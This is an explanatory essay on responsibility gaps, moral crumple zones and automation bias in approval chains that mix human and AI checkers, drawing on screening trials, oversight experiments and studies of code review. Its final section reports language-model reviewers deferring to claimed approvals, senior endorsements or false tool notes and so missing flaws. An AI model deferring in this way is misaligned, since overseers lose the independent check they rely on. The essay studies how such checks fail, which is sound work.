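# Moral crumple zones and responsibility gaps in mixed human and AI approval chains

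## Approval chains and the senses of responsibility

An approval chain is a sequence of checks that a piece of work must pass before it takes effect. A hospital may want a pharmacist to check a doctor's prescription, and a software company will usually want a second programmer to read a change before customers get it. The people whose consent the chain requires are its approvers, and an approver's recorded consent is a sign-off. Until recently, people did nearly all the checks that required judgement. AI systems now do some of them, which makes it harder to say who is responsible when bad work gets through.

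Mixed chains have two basic orders. Either an AI system checks the work before a person signs off, or a person approves the work and an AI system checks it again before it takes effect. The order matters because the first checker may rely on the check still to come, while the second may rely on the verdict already given. Longer chains often contain both orders.

Checks also differ in what they can do. An advisory check produces comments, but the work can proceed regardless. A blocking check can stop the work. An escalating check passes the case to someone else, usually a person with more authority or knowledge of the subject. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, lists halting a process, flagging a case and escalating a decision among the ways an overseer can intervene. It adds that intervening takes both the understanding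 to see that something is wrong and the control to do something about it. A purely advisory checker may have the understanding but lack the control.

Software companies have gone furthest with mixed chains, partly because human review is slow. At the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, the median wait for a first review was often hours, according to its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). Copilot, the AI reviewer on the code-hosting site GitHub, usually finishes in under thirty seconds. By default, it leaves only a comment, which does not count toward the approvals a project requires, according to GitHub's documentation. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option for administrators to count Copilot's approval of a pull request, or proposed change to a program, toward the required number. Administrators can limit this to certain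 files. With the option on, a project that requires two approvals can get one of them from an AI system.

The work under review may also come from an AI system. Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including its own coding agent. GitHub still keeps some separation between author and approver. If a project requires approvals, GitHub does not count a user's own approval of a change that Copilot wrote for them, so another reviewer has to approve it.

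### A bank freezes the wrong accounts

In a hypothetical case, a bank has a rule for holding suspicious payments, and its software freezes the account when a payment matches the rule. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, writes a change to the rule to catch a new kind of fraud. An AI reviewer reads the change and comments that it found no problem. An engineer approves it. An AI release gate, the last automated check before new software goes live, examines the change again and lets it through. But the new rule matches many ordinary payments, and the bank freezes the accounts of thousands of customers who have done nothing wrong.

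The engineer comes after one AI check and before another. The AI reviewer can only advise, while the engineer and the release gate can each block the change. No step escalates the change to the bank's fraud staff, who might have recognised the payments as ordinary.

The case is invented, but banks have done this kind of damage with cruder tools. The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, found in 2022 that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter detected possible fraud. Customers lost access to all their money at the bank for an average of at least two weeks. The same year, the CFPB reported in *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* that the bank had replaced reasonable investigations with a simple set of flags, each of which could trigger a freeze. The CFPB penalised both banks, and neither announcement named an employee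 who had approved the filter.

### What "the engineer was responsible" can mean

The claim that the engineer was responsible for the frozen accounts can mean several things, some of which may be true while others are false. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes causal, role, legal and moral responsibility, four senses adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Answerability should be treated as a fifth sense.

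Causal responsibility is the most general sense. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The engineer's approval was clearly a cause, because the change could not go live without it. The same is true of the agent's code and the release gate's pass. The AI reviewer's comment is a less clear case, because the change could have gone ahead without it, so it was a cause only if the engineer relied on it. The test does not single out one cause as the cause of the outcome, so it cannot settle who is to blame.

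Role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position. The engineer's job included reviewing changes, but that does not settle whether she had to estimate how many payments the new rule would catch or only confirm that the code did what its description said. According to Porter and colleagues, a fair assignment of a role states the duty clearly, suits the context, is within the person's practical power, and does not conflict with the person's other duties.

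Answerability is the obligation to explain oneself to someone entitled to ask. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's account, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a "forum" that can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. The bank's incident review would be such a forum for the engineer, and she may have a good answer for it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of humans and AI, reports a scheme that treats answerability as part of moral responsibility, but in an approval chain it helps to keep the two separate, because an approver can owe an explanation for every sign-off and deserve blame for very few.

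Moral responsibility has stricter requirements. On Porter and colleagues' account, the engineer must have been a cause of the harm and must also meet two conditions. The control condition is that she could practically have chosen otherwise. She could have rejected the change, so she appears to meet this condition, but she may not have had a practical choice if she had forty changes to clear before lunch. The knowledge condition is that she knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, what the change would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) divides the requirements slightly differently, into causal connection, knowledge and freedom to act, and most theories share some version of these. Blame also requires that she fell short of a duty or a reasonable standard of care.

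Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. A customer suing the engineer for negligence under common law would have to show that the engineer owed the customer a duty of care, that the engineer breached it, and that the breach caused a harm of the kind the duty covers. The law can also make an employer pay for an employee's wrong, so the customer may be able to bring the claim against the bank.

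Blame and liability for the harm both require causation, but causation alone establishes neither. Much unfair blame comes from failing to establish causation first, as when people assume the failure is the engineer's because her name is on the approval.

Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but cannot bear duties, blame or liability, since no legal system counts it as a person and most philosophers deny that it is a moral agent. If they are right, only the engineer among the four links in the bank's chain can be at fault. But people outside the chain wrote the agent's instructions and decided what the release gate would test. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that calling a system "autonomous" draws attention away from these decisions.

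### Three failures that people confuse

Medsker and Virmani also write that when an agentic system goes wrong, the failure is "everyone's and no one's". The phrase is apt, but it does not distinguish between two failures that need different remedies. A third failure is also confused with them.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one can properly be held responsible. Suppose the flaw in the bank's new rule shows up only with a combination of payments that nobody had seen before, and everyone involved, including the people who designed the chain, took reasonable care. Then nobody meets the knowledge condition. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such gaps would grow as people lost direct control over their machines, a claim other philosophers dispute.

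Diffusion of responsibility occurs when several people are responsible for an outcome and each relies on the others to catch errors. For example, an engineer skims a change because the AI reviewer found no problems and the release gate is still to come. The team that runs the gate sets loose criteria because an engineer has already approved every change that reaches it. Any of these people could have caught the error and should have. Under the formal definition in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), a person could have prevented an outcome if some action open to them guaranteed its prevention whatever the others did.

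In the third failure, the wrong person gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash. Suppose the bank gave the engineer ninety seconds to review each change and no test data. In its incident report, the bank then correctly concludes that she approved a faulty rule, but doesn't mention whoever set the time limit.

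There is some evidence that people look first to the human when a person and an AI system are both involved in a harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants judged who had caused a harm in a chain of events involving both. When the researchers swapped the two roles, participants consistently rated the human as more of a cause, even where both had performed the same action. But in other versions, where the AI system chose the means or the goal itself, participants rated it as more of a cause than the human. These are judgements about causation, which people may make without assigning blame.

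Blaming the engineer can hide either of the other failures. If there was a gap, she takes blame that nobody deserved, and if there was diffusion, she takes other people's share along with her own.

### Where the ideas come from

The psychology of diffusion of responsibility goes back to a 1968 experiment. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané tried to explain why witnesses to a New York murder had reportedly done nothing. The newspaper account of the murder was inaccurate, but the experiment does not depend on it. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom, and one of the voices, a recording, began to have what sounded like an epileptic seizure. The experimenters varied how many other people each student believed were listening.

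| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the seizure ended | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

More listeners also means more people who might help, so the victim might still be better off with a larger group. Darley and Latané give the chance that at least one of *n* listeners helps as 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*, where each listener acts independently and helps with probability *P*. With the percentages in the table, the chance is 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five, so four extra people did not make help more likely. If all five had been as likely to act as a student who believed they were the only listener, the chance of nobody helping would have been below one in ten thousand. The larger group was worse early on. By 45 seconds into the seizure,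 a lone listener had helped about half the time, while the calculated chance of help from a group of five was zero.

Darley and Latané proposed that the duty to act and any blame for not acting were spread across the group, and that each listener could assume somebody else was already dealing with the emergency. An approver can reason in the same three ways. The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned, and many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Those who believed others were listening said this had not affected what they did, which is a reason to be wary when approvers say an AI check does not affect their decisions.

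The groups were small, and approval chains differ from the intercom experiment in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. Approvers have an assigned duty and can often see the earlier verdict, neither of which was true of the students. So the experiment makes diffusion of responsibility in approval chains plausible but doesn't show how large it would be.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the moral side of the problem "the problem of many hands." So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual answers were to blame whoever was at the top or to blame the whole body. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility and proposed asking what each official had caused and whether the official had acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

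Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, returned to an excuse that any approver might use, that someone else would have done it anyway. If any of the bank's dozen engineers would have approved the change, an excuse that clears one of them clears them all, and nobody is responsible. Thompson instead counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. He also recommends describing the failure narrowly. For example, it is easier to say who was supposed to test the rule on last month's payments than who is responsible for thousands of frozen accounts.

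Thompson concedes that this has a limit, because the individual faults together may still look small beside the harm. He proposes appointing people to oversee the organisation's design and holding them to that duty. He notes that this adds more hands, though with more precisely defined responsibilities.

In her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing and named four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later updated the list for machine learning. The first barrier, many hands, has grown because a company may now build on models that outsiders trained. The second is the habit of treating "bugs" as nobody's fault. Machine learning makes this habit easier to defend than it was in 1996, because a statistical system will always make some errors. A bank whose fraud filter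 stops thousands of honest customers can truthfully say that every filter stops some, but that does not explain why its own stopped so many.

Nissenbaum's third barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Once people have blamed the machine, they stop looking for the humans behind it. In a moral crumple zone, the blame falls on a human instead. Either explanation, "the release gate passed it" or "the engineer approved it", can end an inquiry before it reaches the managers who designed the chain. The fourth barrier, ownership without liability, concerns software companies that keep the rights to their products while disclaiming responsibility for what the products do. If the bank bought its AI reviewer on such terms, the contract may leave the bank to bear the cost of whatever the reviewer missed.

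## What happens to human checking when an AI has checked first

A human check after an AI check may add less safety than their separate error rates suggest. Suppose the bank's AI reviewer misses one faulty change in ten, and the engineer, working alone, also misses one in ten. Together they would miss only one in a hundred if the engineer checked as carefully after the AI reviewer as she would alone, and if the faults it missed were no harder for her to spot than any others. Experiments give reasons to doubt both assumptions, although in several of them the chain still did better than a person alone.

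### Why the second checker may do less

A reliable first check leaves fewer errors to find, so an hour of careful human checking catches fewer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models this. An AI system makes an error with probability *p*, and a person who puts in effort *e* catches the error with probability *q*(*e*), so the final output is correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). If the person earns a reward *R* for each correct output, *q*(*e*) = *e*, and effort costs them *e*²/2, their best choice is *e* = *Rp*. When the AI system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, their effort therefore falls to a tenth, unless the reward grows tenfold.

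Yin and colleagues prove that, with a fixed reward per correct output, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Other payment rules may slow the growth, but if pay depends only on accuracy, it must still rise without limit as *p* approaches zero. Bastani and Cachon, who described the problem earlier, call it the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company might sensibly prefer a less reliable AI system because it keeps people engaged. Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors and paying people to catch them, so that the return on effort depends on how many errors the company plants.

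Few approvers earn a bonus for each correct verdict, but the reasoning also applies if their reward is avoiding an incident. Their incentive to check then depends on the chance of an error multiplied by how bad the consequences would be. An engineer who thinks a missed fault would be a disaster has good reason to keep checking, even when faults are rare.

Reviewers can check less even when they are neither bored nor too trusting. An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used an AI reviewer that knew how often the drafts contained errors and how long checking would take. At an error rate of 5%, a full check took 27 minutes and the expected loss from skipping it was 30 minutes. The reviewer checked every line in 54% of its reviews. At 2%, it checked nothing in about three reviews out of four. *Queue & AI* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of a busy reviewer, whose best level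 of effort is zero when the perceived risk of an error is low enough.

A second checker's effort is also hard for others to see. When the work contains no errors, a careful check and a careless one end in the same sign-off. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone. Social loafing gets worse when nobody can evaluate individual contributions, when a co-worker performs well and when the contributions overlap, according to research summarised in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023). All three conditions can apply when an engineer approves changes that a good AI reviewer has already checked.

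Even a checker who makes an effort may treat the lack of a flag as a clean result. This is partly reasonable, because if an AI reviewer flags most faults, the absence of a flag is evidence that there is no fault. But the chain also needs the engineer's own evidence, and if she merely adopts the AI reviewer's verdict, the bank has recorded the same check twice. Automation bias means relying on an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. Researchers distinguish omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem the system failed to report, from commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong instruction from the system.

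### The robot that missed five defects

Cymek and colleagues tested whether people become less careful when they check after a machine. Their 42 participants, all students, searched 320 images of circuit boards containing 96 defects, which were cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other believed that an industrial robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The robot had inspected nothing, and the experimenters had chosen the marks. Every defect in the first 240 images had a mark, but five of the 24 defects in the last 80 images had none.

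The images appeared blurred, and participants moved a small window over them to bring each part into focus. This let the researchers record how much of each image people searched and for how long. On average, people working alone found 4.23 of the five unmarked defects, while people checking after the robot found 3.30. But both groups uncovered roughly 90% of the image area, and both sped up by about the same amount, from 19 seconds per image in the first block to 11 in the last two. Afterwards, both groups said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task, with no significant difference in their ratings.

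Cymek and colleagues suspect that the people who followed the robot kept moving the window across the board but paid less attention to what it showed. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people working with an automated aid opened the information that would have exposed an error, but missed the error and did not know afterwards what the information had been. People can also look without seeing when no machine is helping them. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a study in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and about 83% of them failed to notice an image of a gorilla in the last scan, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule.

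If that explanation is right, inattention will be hard to detect from outside. A company could log how long its engineers spend on each change, or ask them whether they feel responsible for it, and get the same results from alert and inattentive approvers. The approvers themselves may not know whether they are paying attention.

The study is small, however, with about twenty people in each group and only five chances for each person to miss something. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect. But they had also predicted that people would search less after the robot, and did not find that. They inferred the decline in attention from the missed defects and did not measure attention directly.

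### How many errors get past both checkers

The results allow a rough comparison of different ways to inspect the same boards.

| Who inspects | Defects missed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| A person alone | about 19 |
| The robot alone | 5 |
| The robot, then a person as alert as one working alone | about 0.8 |
| The robot, then a person as alert as those in the experiment | 1.7 |

The last two rows assume that people leave the robot's correct marks in place. A person working alone missed an average of 0.77 of the five defects, so that is how many would escape if people stayed just as alert after the robot had checked. In the experiment, 1.7 escaped. The chain still missed fewer than a tenth as many defects as a person alone, mostly because the robot was so accurate. But a factory that assumed people would stay fully alert when it calculated the chain's safety would let through more than twice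 as many defects as it expected.

Multiplying miss rates can also underestimate how many errors get past both checkers when both are fully alert, because they may find the same cases hard. Suppose that 90% of errors are easy and each checker misses 2% of them, while 10% are hard and each checker misses half. Each checker then misses 6.8% of errors overall, and multiplying the two rates predicts that both will miss 0.46%, or about 5 errors in 1,000. In fact, both miss about 25 in 1,000, nearly all of them hard cases.

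In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists read mammograms after a first reader, which was either an AI system or another radiologist. In 368 double readings of a breast with cancer, the first reader missed the cancer 52 times and the second missed it 45 times. If the misses had been unrelated, both readers would have missed the same cancer about 6 times, but they did so 32 times. The second reader missed the cancer in 62% of the readings where the first had missed it, and in 4% of those where the first had marked it. The second readers could see the first reader's marks, so some of the shared misses may come from relying on the first reader rather than from the difficulty of the image.

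The mixed pairs in Sossavi and colleagues' study were not better overall, even though people and AI systems tend to miss different things. The radiologists were especially likely to miss subtle asymmetries, whereas seven of the eight cancers that the AI system missed were masses. The final decision caught 85.2% of cancers when the AI system read first and 90.7% when a radiologist read first.

### When the AI flags nothing

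The clearest test of whether people catch what an automated aid fails to flag comes from a simulated cockpit. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events needing a response, but it failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

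Students with the aid underestimated it, putting its detection rate at about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Those who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring tended to miss more events. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

Automation bias can affect experienced professionals too. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read the same 60 cases twice, first without AI and six weeks later with it. In cases where the AI system had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers the readers caught (their sensitivity) fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second. When the AI system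 raised a false alarm, however, the readers correctly cleared more healthy women with it than without it.

Reporting on the study, Hall (2026) warns in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the risk of a missed cancer may be highest when the AI finds nothing suspicious. A false alarm at least gives the person reading the mammogram something to examine and reject.

The pattern is even more lopsided in Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. After seeing the AI system's results, radiologists changed a reading from suspicious to clear 168 times and from clear to suspicious only 6 times. Most of the changes to clear were correct, but in 57 of them the woman had cancer. After discussing the suspicious cases, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had caught without AI and caught 16 that they had missed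 without it. Half of the women in the study had cancer, so the absence of an AI flag was a much less reliable sign that a woman was clear than it would be in ordinary screening.

Wrong AI verdicts can mislead people, as can missing ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% even among the most experienced readers. Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict may not help much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists who saw a wrong AI verdict from the start followed it in 36.1% of cases. Those who saw it after their own first reading gave up a correct judgement in 33.9% of cases.

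Yet people can be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, radiologists had about twice the odds of making a correct final decision after an equally wrong first reading when it came from the AI system rather than a person, mainly because they rejected the system's false alarms. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI system. But in 13 readings, their scepticism led them to dismiss a cancer that the AI system had correctly marked.

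A person who looks at less of an image may still check it well. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists. With AI support, the radiologists looked at less of the breast and spent longer on the part that contained the cancer, and their overall accuracy improved. The narrower search helped because the AI usually pointed them to the right place, but it would be dangerous where the AI had missed the cancer.

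### When both checkers are people

People relied on each other in this way before AI systems joined the chain. In an experiment described by Cymek and colleagues, Cymek and Manzey (2022) had two people check the quality of simulated chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second person noticed, checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

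People who monitor a machine together can also check less. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the job with a partner made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The pair's combined result was no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and having a partner began to improve the combined result. This fits social loafing better than distraction by the partner, though the benefit of expecting feedback, seen here in a short experiment, may wear off at work.

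Skitka's report also describes a test of whether a second person protects against automation bias, which compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone on the cockpit task. The pairs missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce, a result that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published. However, the second crew member also had arithmetic problems to solve, so the pairs did not have two people watching full time. Teaching people about automation bias led them to follow fewer wrong instructions but did not help them notice unannounced events. That may be because a wrong instruction gives people a cue to remember their training, and they get no such cue when the aid is silent.

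The wider evidence for double-checking is weak, even though many industries rely on it. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found only nine quantitative studies outside healthcare. The studies covered aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search, and none found that two people detected errors better than one. In healthcare, a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces medication errors, according to Human Reliability (2024). There are too few studies to conclude that second checks are useless.

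In McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, 198 people worked in pairs to identify misrouted trains, and those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. An engineer who opens a change and sees the AI reviewer's verdict at the top of the page is no longer checking fully independently.

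### Why the Swedish screening trial went better

The strongest evidence for mixed checking comes from a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared this standard practice with a system in which AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. The AI-supported system caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard practice, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI-supported system also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's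 *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

The trial divided the work differently from the robot experiment. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The second reading therefore went to the mammograms most likely to show cancer, which made it more productive. Radiologists also seem to catch a larger share of cancers when cancers are common. Without AI, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' radiologists caught 81% of the cancers in a set where half the cases were cancers, whereas the original screeners had caught 61% of the same cancers in ordinary screening. However, the radiologists in the study also raised many more false alarms. The bank's AI reviewer could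 sort changes in a similar way, but at present it only adds a comment to the change, and the engineer has to decide where to concentrate.

Training probably explains less of the difference between the radiologists in the trial, who were specialists doing their normal work, and the people who followed the robot, who were students given a brief practice session. Taib and colleagues' readers were also specialists, and they still missed many of the cancers that the AI system had missed.

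The largest difference may be in what the studies measured. The robot experiment and Taib and colleagues' study closely examined cases that the first checker had missed, where relying on it does the most harm. The Swedish trial counted all cancers, including the many that the AI system helped radiologists find. Suppose an AI system misses one cancer in ten, and radiologists' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in Taib and colleagues' study. That lowers their overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, which a gain of only about 3.6 points on the other cancers would offset.

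So the trial does not contradict the robot experiment, where the chain also caught far more than a person alone. The radiologists could have become less alert to cancers with low AI scores without making the trial's overall result worse, as long as the AI system helped them find enough of the others.

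## What happens when an AI checks work that people have approved

In the bank example, the AI release gate examines the rule change after the engineer has approved it, so its verdict cannot influence hers. But the check can still fail in four ways. The engineer may check less carefully because the gate is still to come. The gate may treat her approval as evidence that the change is sound. If the gate raises no objection, the bank may record a second approval that means very little. If it does object, someone, possibly the engineer herself, has to decide whether to believe it.

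### The extra cancers found in breast screening

The best measurements of an AI check that follows a human one come from breast screening. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports on the PRAIM study of about 462,000 women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used software with an AI "safety net". The radiologist read the mammogram first. If the radiologist called it clear but the AI system rated it highly suspicious, the software showed a warning, marked the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to accept or reject the warning.

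The AI system rated 3,959 examinations as highly suspicious, and the software showed a warning for 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the warnings, or 48%. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of the cancers found in this group. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers.

Overall, screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and led to slightly fewer recalls. This comparison does not isolate the safety net's effect, because the software also tagged many mammograms as normal before anyone read them. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for the mammograms tagged normal, so the researchers corrected for this statistically. Some of the authors work for the company that makes the system.

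An earlier study sent the warnings to a different person. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a Hungarian screening clinic with four sites, where two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. If they decided against a recall but the AI system flagged the mammogram, an additional radiologist reviewed it and made the final decision. In routine use, this raised the number of cancers found from 238 to 249. An earlier pilot at the same sites had found 13 extra cancers in 9,112 examinations. Here too, the first author worked for the system's maker.

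| | PRAIM | Hungarian clinic, routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 260,739 | 15,953 |
| Warnings that a radiologist had to assess | 2,233 (0.9%) | 1,186 (7.4%) |
| Women recalled after a warning | 541 | 48 |
| Cancers found after a warning | 204 | 11 |
| Warnings per cancer found | 11 | 108 |

Both arrangements found between 0.7 and 0.8 more cancers per 1,000 examinations, but the Hungarian clinic needed about ten times as many warnings to find each one. Part of the difference comes from how suspicious a mammogram had to be before the AI system flagged it. In a simulation by Ng and colleagues, the clinic would have received 457 warnings instead of 1,186 with a stricter threshold, and would still have found 10 of the 11 cancers.

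### Relying on the check to come

There is little direct evidence on whether people check less carefully when they know an AI check will follow, but they have an incentive to. In Yin and colleagues' model, a person's optimal effort is *Rp*, where *R* is the reward for a correct output and *p* is the share of the work that contains errors. If an AI check follows, the person's effort matters only for the errors the AI check would miss. If the AI check catches a share *c* of the errors that reach it, optimal effort falls to *Rp*(1 − *c*).

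Suppose the engineer would catch 90% of faults on her own, and the release gate catches 90% of those she misses. The bank might expect 1% of faults to get past both. But in the model, the engineer's effort falls by 90% when the gate is added, so she catches only 9% of faults, and 9.1% get past both checks. The gate therefore barely reduces the share of faults that get through, which would be 10% without it.

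The model leaves out other reasons for the engineer to be careful, including the chance that her mistakes will be exposed. That reason is stronger when the AI check comes second, because every fault the gate catches is one she approved. She might stay careful if the gate reports what she missed, as the prospect of feedback kept people careful in Cymek's monitoring experiment, but probably not if it fixes her mistakes without telling her.

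The screening studies don't settle whether radiologists relax when an AI checks their work. PRAIM recorded reading times only for radiologists who used the AI software, so their times can't be compared with those of radiologists who worked without it. At the Hungarian clinic, the two ordinary readers found 12.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the first pilot and 14.9 in routine use, so there is no sign that they had relaxed. But the two periods covered different women, and the follow-up was too short to reveal most of the cancers that both the readers and the AI system had missed.

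### Whether AI reviewers defer to an earlier approval

The ideal experiment would give an AI reviewer the same work with and without a note that a colleague had approved it. The experiments so far only come close to this.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models whether pieces of code had security flaws, and changed only the text around the code. When the text said that the code had failed its pre-merge checks instead of passing them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 10 percentage points more of the flawed C and C++ functions. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 8 points more, and GPT 5.2 hardly changed. Claude's and Gemini's false alarms rose by even more, so both models were more likely to flag code but no better at telling flawed code from sound code. But the checks were automated, and an AI reviewer might treat a person's approval differently.

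The same researchers also varied who had supposedly written the code. Five open models' flaw detection rates were 13 to 24 points lower when the text named a principal security engineer as the author than when it named a newly hired junior developer. The author's rank made little difference to Claude and Gemini, and GPT 5.2 caught slightly more flaws in code attributed to the senior engineer.

*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how people's verdicts influence AI models' medical diagnoses. It gave seven models the evidence from 1,035 cases and asked for a diagnosis. It then told each model that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a specific diagnosis, which was wrong, and asked it to reconsider. Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' advice than after the neighbours', by between 4.6 and 38.2 percentage points. A stricter test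 with GPT-5-mini changed only the description of the source, and accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbours.

The number of people who supported a diagnosis also mattered. In another test, Fang and colleagues named both the right and the wrong diagnosis and varied how many of five clinicians supported each. GPT-5-mini was right 62% of the time when one clinician supported the correct diagnosis and 90% of the time when four did, although the medical evidence was the same. If AI reviewers treat sign-offs the same way, they will be least likely to object to work that many people have wrongly approved.

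The rank of the person endorsing an answer can also have a large effect. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added a single line to exam questions saying which answer a person favoured. On one set of medical questions, a small DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy fell by 2 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and by 36 points when a board-certified physician did. A physician's endorsement of the right answer raised accuracy by 38 points. Some deference is reasonable because physicians usually know more than students, but a reviewer that adopts the physician's answer no longer checks it independently. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), however, models usually corrected a physician's wrong answer, though they were more likely to adopt it when the physician was senior.

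An earlier verdict can influence an AI checker even when it isn't attributed to a person. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 items from a messaging company's compliance system that another model had misclassified. It corrected 22% of them when it did not see the earlier label and 11% when it did. In a separate test on four kinds of task, earlier low scores lowered new scores least in code review.

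An approval is an assurance that the work is sound, and AI reviewers seem to examine assurances less closely than alarms. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models code to check for security flaws, along with notes from a program-analysis tool, some of them false. False notes that a necessary safeguard was present lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a safeguard was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the safeguard and find it. Radiologists showed a similar pattern in the studies described earlier.

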